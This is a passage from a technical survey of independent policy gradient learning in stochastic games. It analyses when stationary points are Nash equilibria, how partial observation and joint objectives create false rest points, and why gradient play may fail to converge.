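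Zhang and colleagues prove convergence instead of assuming it. They show that softmax gradient play always converges to a Nash equilibrium in a game with a potential, given coverage, small enough steps and stationary policies that are isolated from one another. The isolation condition fails, for example, when an agent has two interchangeable actions, because it can divide its probability between them in any way without affecting anyone's payoff. Zhang and colleagues consider this condition stricter than necessary, but leave open whether the theorem holds without it.

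Convergence to an equilibrium in the limit says little about any finite run. Zhang and colleagues measure the danger with a quantity c, the smallest probability that an agent places on its currently best actions in any state. At a stationary point, c is 1 if the profile is an equilibrium and 0 if it is not. They prove that agent i's gain from deviating is at most

√Kᵢ · (M/c) · (length of agent i's gradient),

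where Kᵢ is the number of its actions and M is here the largest value of 1/d(s). In the prisoner's dilemma at p = 0.99, a player with one parameter per action has a gradient of length 0.014. Since c = 0.01, the bound is 1.98, and the true gain from always defecting is 0.99. Without the factor 1/c, a gradient this small would suggest that the player was almost at an equilibrium.

A run can enter such a region from an ordinary starting point. An agent may learn to play an action very rarely while it is bad, and the action may then become the best one as the other agents change their policies. Zhang and colleagues tested a one-state game with a common payoff, where one player had three actions and the other had two. Both players started by choosing uniformly at random. Even the natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient, stalled between about rounds 100 and 400, when the gradient was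 near zero but a player could still gain by deviating. In general, c can be exponentially small in the number of states, even for a single agent that starts by choosing uniformly.

### Bonuses for randomising

A log barrier adds the logarithms of all action probabilities to an agent's objective, so that making any action very rare becomes costly. In the version that Chen and colleagues use, the weight on each logarithm is λ/(SK), for S states and K actions. The gradient formula gains a term, and at a stationary point

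d(s) πᵢ(a | s) Āᵢ(s, a) / (1 − γ) = (λ/S)(πᵢ(a | s) − 1/K).

The right-hand side is less than (λ/S)πᵢ(a | s). Dividing by πᵢ(a | s) shows that d(s)Āᵢ(s, a)/(1 − γ) is less than λ/S for every action, however rare. By the performance difference lemma, no deviation can gain more than λM, where M is the mismatch coefficient. Chen and colleagues allow for learners that stop slightly early and prove a bound of 2λM. The derivation treats one agent at a time and does not use the potential, so it also applies to general-sum games.

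In the prisoner's dilemma with a weight of 0.01 on each logarithm, the only stationary point is p = 0.0099. Without the barrier, mutual cooperation is a rest point but not a Nash equilibrium. With it, the players leave mutual cooperation at a steady speed, but they still cooperate with a small probability at the stationary point.

An entropy bonus is more common in practice. It rewards an agent for the randomness of its choices, weighted by a constant τ. If the bonus accumulates along the path of play like any other reward, a finite stationary point under coverage satisfies

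πᵢ(a | s) ∝ exp(Q̄ᵢ(s, a)/τ),

where the Q-values include future bonuses. This is an equilibrium, but of a modified game in which randomness is worth something. In the prisoner's dilemma, p is 0.27 for τ = 1 and about 0.00005 for τ = 0.1. Zhang and colleagues chose the log barrier because they could not prove equally strong results for entropy, and they do not claim that it works better in practice. They also avoided weighting their penalty by visitation. Its gradient would then depend on the other agents' parameters, and the agents could no longer learn independently.

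### Local optima under partial observation

Softmax can still represent every state-dependent policy, at least in the limit, but an agent with limited observations must use the same action probabilities in all the states it cannot distinguish. Peshkin and colleagues prove that, under this restriction, some local optima of gradient learning are not Nash equilibria.

Their proof uses two agents with a common payoff V(w₁, w₂) and one parameter each. Suppose that when w₂ = c, the payoff as a function of w₁ has a peak at a and a higher peak at b. Suppose also that c is the best choice of w₂ whether w₁ is a or b. At (a, c), neither agent gains from a small change to its own parameter, but agent 1 would gain by switching to b.

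The proof describes a payoff function but gives no game that produces it, and the equivalence theorem rules out such a game under its four assumptions. A very small single-agent problem shows how limited observation can create the two peaks.

The agent acts twice and cannot tell the two moments apart. It earns 1 for choosing A both times, 2 for choosing B both times, and nothing for a mixture. If it chooses A with probability p, its return is proportional to

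p² + 2(1 − p)².

The slope of the return at p = 1 is 2, and p cannot exceed 1, so always choosing A is stationary, although always choosing B would give twice the return. The return is lowest at p = ⅔, and a gradient learner that starts above this value ends up always choosing A.

Coverage does not help. Let the game start before the first action with probability 0.6, and directly in the states "after A" and "after B" with probability 0.2 each. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return becomes

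J = 0.54(p² + 2(1 − p)²) + 0.2p + 0.4(1 − p).

Every state now has a positive starting probability, but p = 1 is still stationary. The slope there is 0.88. The return is 0.74, compared with 1.48 at p = 0. Learners that start with p above about 0.73 move to p = 1.

### Where the proof breaks

The policy gradient formula and the performance difference lemma, both used in the equivalence proof, still hold in this example. Both multiply the advantage of B in each state by an expected discounted number of visits to that state. The table gives the advantages and visits for an agent that always chooses A, and the visits it would make if it always chose B.

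| State | Advantage of B | Visits if always A | Visits if always B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first action | −0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| After A | −1 | 0.74 | 0.2 |
| After B | +2 | 0.2 | 0.74 |

With the current visits as weights, the first-order effect of moving towards B is −0.54 − 0.74 + 0.40 = −0.88. With the visits after the switch, the actual gain is −0.54 − 0.20 + 1.48 = +0.74. Both sums use the same advantages, but these have different signs, so changing the weights can change the sign of the total.

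The proof for observed states avoids this by choosing the best action in each state separately, so that no term of the sum is negative. Here the agent would have to choose B more often after B but not elsewhere, which it cannot do because one number controls its choice in all three states. The proof therefore cannot replace the sum with a maximum in each state, and gradient domination fails. The best permitted first-order gain is zero, so with a mismatch coefficient of 3.7 the lemma would bound the gain by zero, but the actual gain is 0.74.

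Game theorists call this imperfect recall, because the agent forgets whether it has already acted. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) proves that the stationary points of such a problem are exactly its equilibria under causal decision theory, in which the agent considers changing its action at one moment and assumes that it will follow its policy at every other. Always choosing A is such an equilibrium, because a single B would reduce the payoff from 1 to 0. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) extends the correspondence to games with several players. A stationary point is therefore still an equilibrium, but in a weaker sense that ignores deviations that change the agent's action at both moments.

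Finding the best policy is hard in general. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) shows that it is NP-complete to decide whether some strategy reaches a target value or every strategy falls short of it by a fixed margin. So a fast method that always avoids poor stationary points is unlikely to exist.

### Games with a stationary point and no equilibrium

With two agents, limited observation can leave a game without any equilibrium in the permitted policies. Let two players act twice each, with neither able to tell the moments apart. On the first action, player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if their actions match and pays 1 if they differ. On the second, each player earns ½ for repeating its own first action. If p and q are the players' probabilities of A and the discount factor is 0.9, player 1's return is

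(2p − 1)(2q − 1) + 0.45(p² + (1 − p)²).

Player 2's return has the opposite sign on the first term and q in place of p in the second.

Each return is strictly convex in the player's own probability, so only "always A" and "always B" can be best replies. If both players use one of these, either player 1 gains by switching to match or player 2 gains by switching to differ, so no equilibrium exists. The point p = q = ½ is stationary because both slopes are zero there. Each player's return is 0.225, the lowest it can get against the other's policy, and switching to "always A" or "always B" would double it. Starting some runs at the second action, with all four combinations of first actions equally likely, gives coverage but does not change these results, because it adds a constant to both returns. Fink's existence theorem does not apply because it requires the players to observe the state.

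### What memory can and cannot repair

An agent that remembers its observations and actions can behave differently in situations that look alike. It can again make separate choices, but now for each history, and play has to visit those histories too.

Suppose the single agent with coverage can remember whether it has acted and what it chose. It now has three separate probabilities of choosing A: one for its first action, one after A and one after B. If all three are 1, the return is 0.74. The slopes for the first action and the choice after A are 0.34 and 0.54, which keep both probabilities at 1. The slope for the choice after B is zero because the agent never has a memory of choosing B. The policy is therefore still stationary, and it still earns half of what always choosing B would. The agent is in the same position as in the entry game, even though play visits every state of the environment.

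Independent gradient learners can reach poor local optima, but they do not always do so. Peshkin and colleagues trained two softmax agents on a 6 × 5 soccer field against an opponent with a fixed strategy. Each agent could see only who had the ball and what was in the four neighbouring cells. The agents, which learned independently by policy gradient, did considerably better than a central Q-learner with the same limited view. The Q-learner sometimes found a good policy and sometimes a bad one. Giving the gradient learners a four-state memory did not appreciably improve their play. Peshkin and colleagues could not compute the best achievable result, so it is unknown how close the agents came to it.

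### Shared parameters in function approximation

When there are too many states for a table, an agent computes its action probabilities from features of the state, for instance with a neural network. Changing one parameter then changes the policy in many states. If two states have the same features, the policy must assign them the same action probabilities, as it would if the agent could not tell them apart. The same conflict arises if the features differ but the policy has too few parameters to treat the states separately.

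The size of the problem depends on how much the parameters restrict the agent. Let F be the best first-order gain the agent could get by changing its policy separately in every state, and let F₀ be the best its parameters allow. The gradient domination proof still shows that no deviation gains more than MF, but a learner can only observe that F₀ is small. For the agent that always chooses A, F₀ is 0 and F is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so the bound is 3.7 × 0.4 = 1.48, while the true gain is 0.74. A richer policy class reduces the difference between F and F₀, and therefore the possible loss at a stationary point.

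Another option is to approximate the values and leave the policy unrestricted. Ding and colleagues do this for games with a potential where the averaged Q-values are linear functions of known features. Each agent estimates its linear function from sampled play and uses it to update its action probabilities in each state separately. The number of samples needed to reach an ε-equilibrium grows as 1/ε⁵, even if there are infinitely many states. At this equilibrium, no agent can gain more than ε by switching to any other policy that depends on the state.

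### Attracting points in continuous games

If agents choose real numbers instead of probabilities over finitely many actions, a point can attract gradient play even though a player sits at the worst choice for itself. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, construct a whole family of such games from quadratic payoffs. One member has payoffs

u₁ = −x₁² − 3x₁x₂ and u₂ = ½x₂² + x₁x₂,

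where player 1 chooses x₁ and player 2 chooses x₂. Both gradients are zero at (0, 0). If player 1 stays there, player 2's payoff is ½x₂², so player 2 would gain by moving any distance in either direction.

Gradient play nevertheless spirals back to (0, 0). If x₂ rises to 1, player 2's gradient, x₁ + x₂, at first pushes x₂ further from 0. But player 1's gradient is then −3, so x₁ quickly falls far enough to reverse the sign of player 2's gradient, which brings x₂ back. If player 2's step size is more than twice player 1's, the players move away from (0, 0) instead.

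Mazumdar and colleagues find such attractors in two-player zero-sum games as well. In games with a potential, they prove that every attracting point is a local Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains from a small change. A larger change may still benefit a player, as with the agent that always chooses A. In their experiments on linear-quadratic games, gradient play often fails to converge to the equilibrium.

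Gradient domination rules out both kinds of failure in finite games with direct parameterisation and coverage.

### Conditions on the policy class

Chen and Li (2022), in *Decentralized Policy Gradient for Nash Equilibria Learning of General-sum Stochastic Games*, look for conditions under which the equivalence survives with continuous states, continuous actions and parameterised policies. They assume that:

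- the distribution of the initial state does not depend on the parameters;
- rewards are bounded, each agent's parameters come from a closed, bounded and convex set, and the probability (or density) of every action in every state is a smooth, concave function of the parameters;
- the gradient of the logarithm of the policy is bounded and does not change too abruptly;
- play visits every state under all parameters.

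From these assumptions they derive gradient domination, and from that the equivalence of stationary points and Nash equilibria.

The concavity assumption holds only if every action's probability is affine in the policy parameters, because the probabilities sum to one and concave functions can sum to a constant only if each is affine. This excludes softmax and most neural networks. It also excludes Gaussian policies on a bounded action set, which Chen and Li list as an example that satisfies the assumption. A Gaussian density truncated to the set must be rescaled to integrate to one, and the rescaled density cannot be concave in the parameters for every action.

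Even linear policies do not guarantee that stationary points are optimal. Suppose the agent that acts twice, with coverage, can only choose p between 0.01 and 0.99. Both action probabilities are linear in p, their logarithms have bounded gradients, and all four assumptions hold. But p = 0.99 is stationary with a return of 0.73, while p = 0.01 gives 1.46. Chen and Li's proof replaces each state's visitation after the deviation with M times its current visitation. This gives an upper bound only if no state contributes a negative term, and two of the three states in this example do. Their existence theorem fails for the same reason. The two-player game without an equilibrium also meets the assumptions when p and q stay between 0.01 and 0.99.

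When there are finitely many states, the argument works if we also require each agent's parameter set to be a product of convex sets, one for each state. The largest term in each state is then never negative, so the equivalence holds for deviations within the class. This condition covers direct parameterisation with a minimum probability for every action, which Daskalakis and colleagues use for exploration, but not policies that share parameters across states.

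### Positive results for limited observation

Recent positive results recover separate choices by restricting the game. In a game with decoupled dynamics, each agent's local state depends only on its own past states and actions, and agents affect each other only through their rewards. Cars in separate lanes and transmitters sharing a radio channel roughly fit this description. If the other agents' policies are fixed, their states evolve independently of anything agent i does or sees. Averaging over those states gives agent i a Markov decision process on its own state, with rewards that may change over time, so the one-step condition applies even though the agent never observes the others' states.

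*Markov Games with Decoupled Dynamics* (2023) uses this structure in games with a potential and a fixed number of steps. Each agent repeatedly estimates its averaged Q-values from sampled play and shifts part of its policy towards the best action in each local state. The agents learn an approximate Nash equilibrium if every state has a positive probability of occurring at every step.

*Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) drops the assumption that agents see their own states. Each agent receives only noisy observations and chooses actions based on a window of its last m observations and the actions between them. Treating each window as a state gives a fully observed substitute game, but its transitions are only approximately right because older observations may still carry information about the state.

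To control this error, Jordan and Kamgarpour assume filter stability: every new action and observation shrinks the difference between any two beliefs about the hidden state by a factor of at least 1 − ρ. This holds if states mix quickly and observations are noisy enough. An ε-equilibrium of the substitute game is then an equilibrium of the real game up to an error of

ε + 8H²(1 − ρ)ᵐ⁻¹,

where H is the number of steps and each reward is between 0 and 1. The guarantee covers deviations that use an agent's entire history, although the equilibrium policies use only the window.

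The three settings differ in what an agent sees and in what a deviating agent may use:

| Work | What each agent observes | Deviations covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | The full state, its own actions and rewards | Any policy that depends on the full state |
| *Markov Games with Decoupled Dynamics* | Its own local state, its own actions and rewards | Policies that depend on the local state and the time step |
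| Jordan and Kamgarpour | Noisy observations of its local state, its own actions and rewards | Policies that depend on its full history of observations and actions |

The complexity of Jordan and Kamgarpour's method does not grow exponentially with the number of agents, unlike in earlier work on cooperative games with partial observation, which also required the agents to share information. However, the number of possible windows grows exponentially with their length m. With 100 steps and ρ = ½, the second error term falls below 0.1 only at m = 21, and with two actions and two observations there are about two trillion windows of that length.

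Jordan and Kamgarpour also assume coverage, here of windows of recent history. They assume that every observation has some minimum probability in every state, that agents sometimes act at random, and that there is a bound on how much more often a best reply would encounter each window than the current policy does. This bound is a mismatch coefficient for histories, and they leave open which games keep it small. In simulations of a shared transmission channel and a cooperative grid world, the agents' policies converged and came closer to an equilibrium of the real game as the window grew.

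## Gradient descent on a single joint objective

In some gradient methods for stochastic games, a single computation adjusts all the agents' policies together to reduce one joint function, instead of each agent adjusting its own policy to increase its own return. The function measures how far the policy profile is from equilibrium, and it is zero at an equilibrium. Descent can still stop at a positive value, where the profile is not an equilibrium, even in a finite game in which play visits every state.

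### The program of Filar and Vrieze

The best-known function of this kind comes from Filar and Vrieze's textbook. Its variables are the policies and a guess vᵢ(s) at the value of each state for each agent. For two agents, the guesses assign player 1's action a₁ the worth

q₁(s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) [ r₁(s, a₁, a₂) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) v₁(s′) ],

where the outer sum runs over player 2's actions and the inner one over next states. Player 2's q₂(s, a₂) has the same form with the roles exchanged. The program is to minimise

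f(v, π) = Σₛ [ v₁(s) − Σ π₁(a₁ | s) q₁(s, a₁) ] + Σₛ [ v₂(s) − Σ π₂(a₂ | s) q₂(s, a₂) ]

under the constraint that no action is worth more than its state:

q₁(s, a₁) ≤ v₁(s) and q₂(s, a₂) ≤ v₂(s) for every state and action.

The policies must also be valid probabilities. The Bellman error of an action is gᵢ(s, a) = qᵢ(s, a) − vᵢ(s), which equals the averaged advantage when the guesses vᵢ are the true values of the profile.

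Because each agent's probabilities sum to one, f is the sum of the products πᵢ(a | s) · (vᵢ(s) − qᵢ(s, a)) over agents, states and actions. The constraint keeps every product nonnegative, so f is zero only if every product is zero. In that case, every action an agent plays is worth exactly vᵢ(s), and no other action is worth more. This is the one-step condition, so the profile is an equilibrium. Conversely, an equilibrium together with its true values satisfies the constraint and makes every product zero. Since every discounted game has an equilibrium, the global minimum is always zero, and the profiles that attain it are exactly the equilibria.

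Filar and colleagues' program has the same form for any number of agents. They trace the approach to a 1964 quadratic program by Mangasarian and Stone for two-player, single-round games.

The constraint is essential. Without it, every profile's true values give f = 0, as Prasad and Bhatnagar prove, because the profile's weighted advantages sum to zero. The objective f then also has no lower limit, since lowering all of one agent's guesses by 1 lowers f by 1 − γ for each state.

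When the constraint holds, a small f guarantees an approximate equilibrium. The smallest guesses that satisfy the constraint are the values each player would get from its best reply. In the shared-resource game with fifty-fifty play, each player's shortfall under these guesses is 0.114, so f = 0.227. Dividing f by 1 − γ gives an upper bound of 2.27 on any gain from deviating, while the true gain is 0.147.

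### Where descent gets stuck

Consider a prisoner's dilemma that repeats for ever in a single state. Each round pays 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 to a lone defector against −2 for the cooperator. If the players cooperate with probabilities p and q, player 1 can gain 3 − 2q per round by defecting instead of cooperating. With the smallest permitted guesses, the objective is

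f = p(3 − 2q) + q(3 − 2p) = 3(p + q) − 4pq.

Mutual defection, the only equilibrium, gives f = 0. Mutual cooperation is a strict local minimum with f = 2. If player 1 cooperates slightly less often, its own unexploited gain falls at a rate of 1, but player 2's rises at a rate of 2, because defecting is more attractive against a player who sometimes defects. So f rises, and descent returns to mutual cooperation. With small steps, descent ends at mutual cooperation from every start with p + q above 1.5, an eighth of all profiles.

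No local minimum with a positive objective can be an equilibrium, whatever its guesses. If it were, we could keep the policies fixed and move the guesses in a straight line to the true values. The objective and the constraints are linear in the guesses, so every point on the line would be permitted and f would fall steadily to zero. The starting point would therefore not be a local minimum. The same argument shows that no Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point with a positive objective can be an equilibrium. A KKT point is a constrained stationary point, where no permitted small change lowers f to first order.

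Prasad, Prashanth and Bhatnagar (2014) recall in *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Learning Nash Equilibria in N-player General-Sum Games* that every local minimum of Filar and Vrieze's optimization program for two-player zero-sum games is global. The prisoner's dilemma shows that this need not hold for general-sum games.

### A rank condition that never holds

Prasad and Bhatnagar look for a condition under which a KKT point must be an equilibrium. Write x for a probability πᵢ(a | s) and y for the matching slack vᵢ(s) − qᵢ(s, a). Both must be non-negative, and f = Σ xy, so

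∇f = Σ (x∇y + y∇x).

At a KKT point, ∇f also equals Σ (α∇y + β∇x), where the multipliers α and β are non-negative, α is zero wherever y is positive, and β is zero wherever x is positive. If all the vectors ∇x and ∇y are linearly independent, the coefficients in the two sums must match, so β = y. An action with positive probability then has y = β = 0, so every product xy is zero and the point is an equilibrium.

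Their condition ensures this independence through two requirements. The gradients of the constraints that hold with equality must be independent, and the gradients of the other constraints must remain independent after we subtract their components in the span of the first group. They express the second requirement as a matrix having full rank.

The condition can't hold in any game where some agent has more than one action in some state. The program has two constraints for every agent, state and action. Its variables are one probability for each of these, plus one guess for every agent and state. Such a game therefore has more constraints than variables, so the constraint gradients can't all be independent, even at equilibria. The resulting theorem, that gradient methods find equilibria whenever every KKT point meets the condition, is correct but doesn't apply to any such game.

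The objective can still be used to test whether a point is an equilibrium. Prasad and Bhatnagar apply it to a game in which two agents collect two objects on a 4 × 4 grid, with a reward of 1 for an object and a penalty of ½ for landing on the same cell. Even this small game needs 9,632 variables and 16,676 constraints. Plain steepest descent gets stuck at the constraint boundaries, so they use an interior method by Herskovits that steers away from them. The objective fell from about 102 to nearly zero in 278 iterations. This certifies an approximate equilibrium in this game but doesn't guarantee that the method will find one in other games.

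### What separates it from independent learning

In the same prisoner's dilemma, independent gradient play reaches mutual defection from every start. The slope of player 1's payoff per round in p is −(3 − 2q), which is never above −1, and player 2's slope has the same form. Player 1's gradient leaves out the effect of p on player 2's gain from defecting. The joint objective includes this effect, which creates the false minimum.

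Gradient descent on a joint objective lowers that objective at every step, so its convergence is comparatively easy to show, but it may converge to a profile that is not an equilibrium. Where the equivalence theorem applies, all stationary points of independent learning are Nash equilibria, but the learning process is not guaranteed to converge.

Other joint objectives have the same difficulty. *Convex Markov Games* (2024) minimises an upper bound on exploitability, the most that any agent could gain by deviating. The bound uses the agents' projected gradients and takes little computation, and the method works well empirically, but the bound is non-convex, so plain descent need not find its global minimum. *Learning Nash Equilibrium for General-Sum Markov Games from Batch Data* (2016) trains a neural network on recorded play to reduce a sum of Bellman errors. It proves that a small enough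 sum gives a weak form of approximate equilibrium, but does not establish whether training can make the sum that small.

A joint objective that is easy to compute, well behaved and free of false minima probably doesn't exist. Descent on such an objective would find approximate equilibria quickly in every game. Computing an equilibrium is PPAD-hard outside two-player zero-sum games (*Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, 2026), so a fast general method would also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast algorithm.

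The programs are still useful in proofs, where one can construct a global minimum instead of searching for it. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* (2023) does this for a class of many-player games. It starts from a correlated solution, in which a shared random signal may coordinate the agents. It then keeps each agent's action probabilities but has the agents randomise independently, and shows that the result is a global minimum and hence a Nash equilibrium.

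### A descent direction meant to avoid local minima

Prasad and colleagues claim to have solved the problem of local minima with a different direction of descent. They build on *General-sum stochastic games* (Prasad and Bhatnagar, 2012), which splits the program into one small problem for each agent and state. In the later version, a point solves all the small problems if it satisfies the constraint and πᵢ(a | s) · gᵢ(s, a) = 0 for every action, which is again the one-step condition.

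Their algorithms have two parts. A critic adjusts the guesses towards the true values of the current profile, and an actor changes the policies more slowly:

πᵢ(a | s) ← Proj[ πᵢ(a | s) − b · √πᵢ(a | s) · |gᵢ(s, a)| · sgn( ∂f/∂πᵢ(a | s) ) ].

Here b is the step size, and sgn is the sign function, smoothed near zero. Each probability moves opposite to the derivative of f with respect to it, so for fixed guesses f falls to first order. The size of the move depends on the Bellman error instead of the slope, so the update is supposed to stop only where each action has zero probability or zero error, and not at an ordinary local minimum.

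Such a rest point is still not a Nash equilibrium if an agent never plays an action that has a positive Bellman error. Prasad and colleagues argue that these points are unstable because the action's probability would grow near them. They conclude that the algorithms converge with probability one to a Nash equilibrium in any finite discounted game where play keeps returning to every state under every strategy profile.

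OFF-SGSP, the offline version, needs the complete rules of the game, and its computation per iteration grows exponentially with the number of agents. ON-SGSP learns from play. Each agent observes the state and everyone's actions and rewards, but not their policies, and estimates all agents' values. This is much more information than independent gradient play uses. Prasad and colleagues justify this requirement by citing a result by Hart and Mas-Colell on the limits of learners that ignore the others' payoffs.

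### Testing the convergence claim

The instability argument has a gap. It assumes that if agent i's own Bellman error for an action is positive, then the derivative of f with respect to that action's probability is negative. But Prasad and colleagues themselves show that the derivative is minus the sum of all the agents' Bellman errors, each averaged over what happens when agent i takes the action. If the action helps agent i by 1 and hurts another agent by 2, the derivative is positive.

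This happens in the prisoner's dilemma above. At p = q = ½, cooperating lowers player 1's expected payoff by 1 relative to its current policy and raises player 2's by 2. The sum is +1, so the rule makes player 1 cooperate more. In general the sum is 4q(1 − p), which is positive whenever q > 0 and p < 1. The players converge to mutual cooperation from every start at which both cooperate with positive probability, even though either player would gain by defecting from it. The game has only one state, so it meets the assumption about visiting states.

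The rule also has no objective to descend once the critic has found the true values, because f is then zero at every profile and the algorithms never enforce the constraint that would exclude profiles that are not equilibria. In a two-player zero-sum game, the agents' Bellman errors then cancel, the derivative is zero, and the actor stops at its current profile. Prasad and colleagues notice that a zero sign could create false rest points and assume that there are none. Every zero-sum game in which some profile is not an equilibrium violates that assumption.

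Using the sign of each agent's own Bellman error would repair the instability argument and make the method a form of independent learning, since the agents would no longer need each other's rewards. It would still not prove that the policies converge. The conference version, *Two-Timescale Algorithms for Learning Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Prasad, Prashanth and Bhatnagar, 2015), assumes that the idealised, continuous-time version of the rule has a set of stable rest points. Both versions concede that the policies could in principle converge to an unstable rest point, and the experiments add small random deviations to prevent this.

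Another problem is that ON-SGSP multiplies the sign by the absolute value of a single sampled error, so its update need not vanish at a randomised equilibrium. For example, if an action's errors are +1 and −1 equally often, their mean is zero but their mean absolute value is 1.

### What the experiments measure

One experiment uses a single-state game from Hart and Mas-Colell, with three actions per player. If both players choose one of the first two actions, player 1 wins 1 when they match and player 2 wins 1 when they differ. If only one player chooses the third action, the other wins 1. If both choose it, both win 1. The game has two equilibria, one in which both always choose the third action and one in which both choose each of the first two with equal probability. Prasad and colleagues used the game to compare ON-SGSP with Nash Q-learning and with Friend Q-learning, in which each agent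 assumes the others will help it. They ran each method 100 times for 10,000 rounds.

| Outcome | Nash Q-learning | Friend Q-learning | ON-SGSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both mix the first two actions | 2% | 0% | 99% |
| Both choose the third action | 3% | 60% | 1% |
| No convergence, or not an equilibrium | 95% | 40% | 0% |

The theory does not explain this striking result. The players' payoffs add up to 2 if both choose the third action and to 1 otherwise. With exact values, the sign rule therefore never lowers the probability of the third action, so it cannot reach the mixed equilibrium from a start that gives that action any weight. Something else in the implementation must have produced the 99%, possibly the noise from sampled errors or the step sizes. The proof requires the policies to change more slowly than the values, but in the experiments they change faster.

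In the larger experiment, two agents try to stay close together on a 30 × 30 grid, so the game has 900 × 900 = 810,000 states. With ON-SGSP, the agents ended up within a 4 × 4 area after about 20 million steps, which took 42 minutes. Nash Q-learning brought them within an 8 × 8 area but had not settled after 50 million steps, which took nearly 50 hours. Friend Q-learning drove them to an 8 × 8 area in a corner within about 30,000 steps, without exploring the rest of the grid well.

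Both agents receive the same reward, which depends only on the distance between them. Their Bellman errors therefore all have the same sign, so this game cannot expose the fault in the rule. The experiment also measures the distance between the agents, not how much an agent could gain by deviating. For OFF-SGSP, on a 3 × 3 grid, Prasad and colleagues instead plot f falling towards zero, but f would do this for any policies once the critic had converged.

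## Whether independent gradient learning converges at all

With coverage, any limit of gradient play is a Nash equilibrium, but gradient play may not converge. A step that raises one agent's return may lower another's, so the agents can keep changing their policies forever.

### No common function to climb

Gradient play would be ordinary gradient ascent if a single function Φ of all the agents' policies had the same slope in each agent's policy as that agent's own return. This is easy to test when two players each control a single probability, p₁ and p₂. If Φ exists, the rate at which player 1's slope changes with p₂ must equal the rate at which player 2's slope changes with p₁, because both are the mixed second derivative of Φ. Zhang, Imani and colleagues (2026) give the general version in *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning*. If the joint gradient comes from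 a single function, its Jacobian, the matrix of all these rates, is symmetric. The converse also holds on an open region without holes.

The shared-resource game fails this test. At p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0, player 1's slope changes with p₂ at the rate −0.9, while player 2's slope changes with p₁ at the rate 6.3, so no single function can have both as its mixed second derivative. *Gradient play in stochastic games* identifies the lack of such a function as a major obstacle to proving convergence in general.

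### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the choices match and pays 1 if they differ. This is a stochastic game with one state, so coverage holds automatically. Discounting multiplies both returns by the same constant, so it is enough to analyze a single round. Let x and y be the amounts by which the players' probabilities of heads exceed ½. Player 1's expected payoff is then 4xy and player 2's is −4xy.

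The slopes are 4y for player 1 and −4x for player 2. The cross-effects, 4 and −4, have opposite signs, so the two players are not climbing the same function. The only stationary point is x = y = 0. If y were positive, for example, player 1 would be stationary only at the upper limit x = ½, where player 2's slope is −2 and y would fall.

One round of gradient play with step size η replaces x with x + 4ηy and y with y − 4ηx. The squared distance from the equilibrium becomes

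(x + 4ηy)² + (y − 4ηx)² = (1 + 16η²)(x² + y²).

Every step therefore takes the players further from the only stationary point. With η = 0.05, the distance grows by about 2% per round, and the players circle the equilibrium once every 32 rounds. If they start at a distance of 0.1, one of them reaches a probability of 0 or 1 after 80 to 90 rounds.

From then on, the players never come closer to the equilibrium than ½. Each gradient step increases the distance, and whenever the projection cuts a probability back, it sets that probability to 0 or 1, which is ½ away from its equilibrium value. The most each player could gain by deviating alone, summed over both players, is 2|x| + 2|y|, which therefore stays at least 1. Smaller steps slow the outward drift but cannot reverse it. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the players circle the equilibrium at a constant distance.

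The players' average probabilities do stay close to ½. But as Daskalakis and colleagues point out, the proof that averaging works in one-state zero-sum games relies on convexity, which stochastic games generally lack.

### Why gradient play leaves fully randomised equilibria

Near a rest point, the eigenvalues of the Jacobian describe how small displacements evolve. A displacement grows if the real part of its eigenvalue is positive, shrinks if it is negative, and rotates if the eigenvalue is purely imaginary.

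If every agent plays every action with positive probability in every state at an equilibrium, then each agent's advantages, averaged over the other agents' actions, are all zero. By the performance difference lemma, each agent then gets the same return from every policy while the others keep theirs. An agent's gradient, taken along directions that keep its action probabilities summing to one, therefore doesn't depend on its own policy, so the diagonal of the Jacobian is zero. The eigenvalues then sum to zero, so their real parts can't all be negative. Either some small displacement from the equilibrium grows, or all the real parts are zero, as in matching pennies.

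The same behaviour occurs in the two-state game of Zinkevich and colleagues, in which each player can keep play in its own state or send it to the other. Both players randomise in the game's only time-independent equilibrium. Player 1 has less reason to send when player 2 sends more often, but player 2 has more reason to send when player 1 does. At the equilibrium, the off-diagonal entries of the Jacobian of the gradient dynamics therefore have opposite signs. The diagonal entries are zero, so the eigenvalues are purely imaginary, and gradient play with finite steps spirals away from the equilibrium.

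### The limits of uncoupled rules

A different learning rule might do better than gradient play, but *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that no uncoupled rule converges to equilibrium in all games, even among games with a single equilibrium. A rule is uncoupled, as gradient play is, if each player's adjustment depends on its own payoff function and everyone's current strategies, but not on the other players' payoff functions. The theorem covers smooth, deterministic rules in continuous time whose rest points attract nearby strategies at a steady rate. It doesn't assume that players try to improve their payoffs.

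Their example with finitely many actions is a game that James Jordan introduced in 1993. Three players sit in a ring, each with two actions, and each earns 1 for choosing differently from the next player and 0 for choosing the same. In the only equilibrium, every player chooses each action with probability ½. Gradient play linearized at this equilibrium has eigenvalues −2 and 1 ± 1.73i. The complex pair has positive real part, so the players spiral outwards even with infinitely small steps.

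To see why every other uncoupled rule also fails, suppose that one always converges in this game and in all games with nearly the same payoffs. Player 3 wants to differ from player 1, so player 1's equilibrium probability must leave player 3 indifferent. By slightly changing only player 3's payoffs, we can move this probability to any value z close to ½, while the other two equilibrium probabilities stay at ½. The rule must be stationary at the new equilibrium, so player 1 doesn't move at (z, ½, ½). But player 1's adjustment doesn't depend on player 3's payoffs, so player 1 doesn't move at (z, ½, ½) in the original game either.

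Player 1's movement near the original equilibrium therefore doesn't depend on its own probability, so the corresponding diagonal entry of the Jacobian is zero. The same argument applies to the other players, so the eigenvalues sum to zero and can't all have negative real parts. This contradicts the assumption that the equilibrium is attracting.

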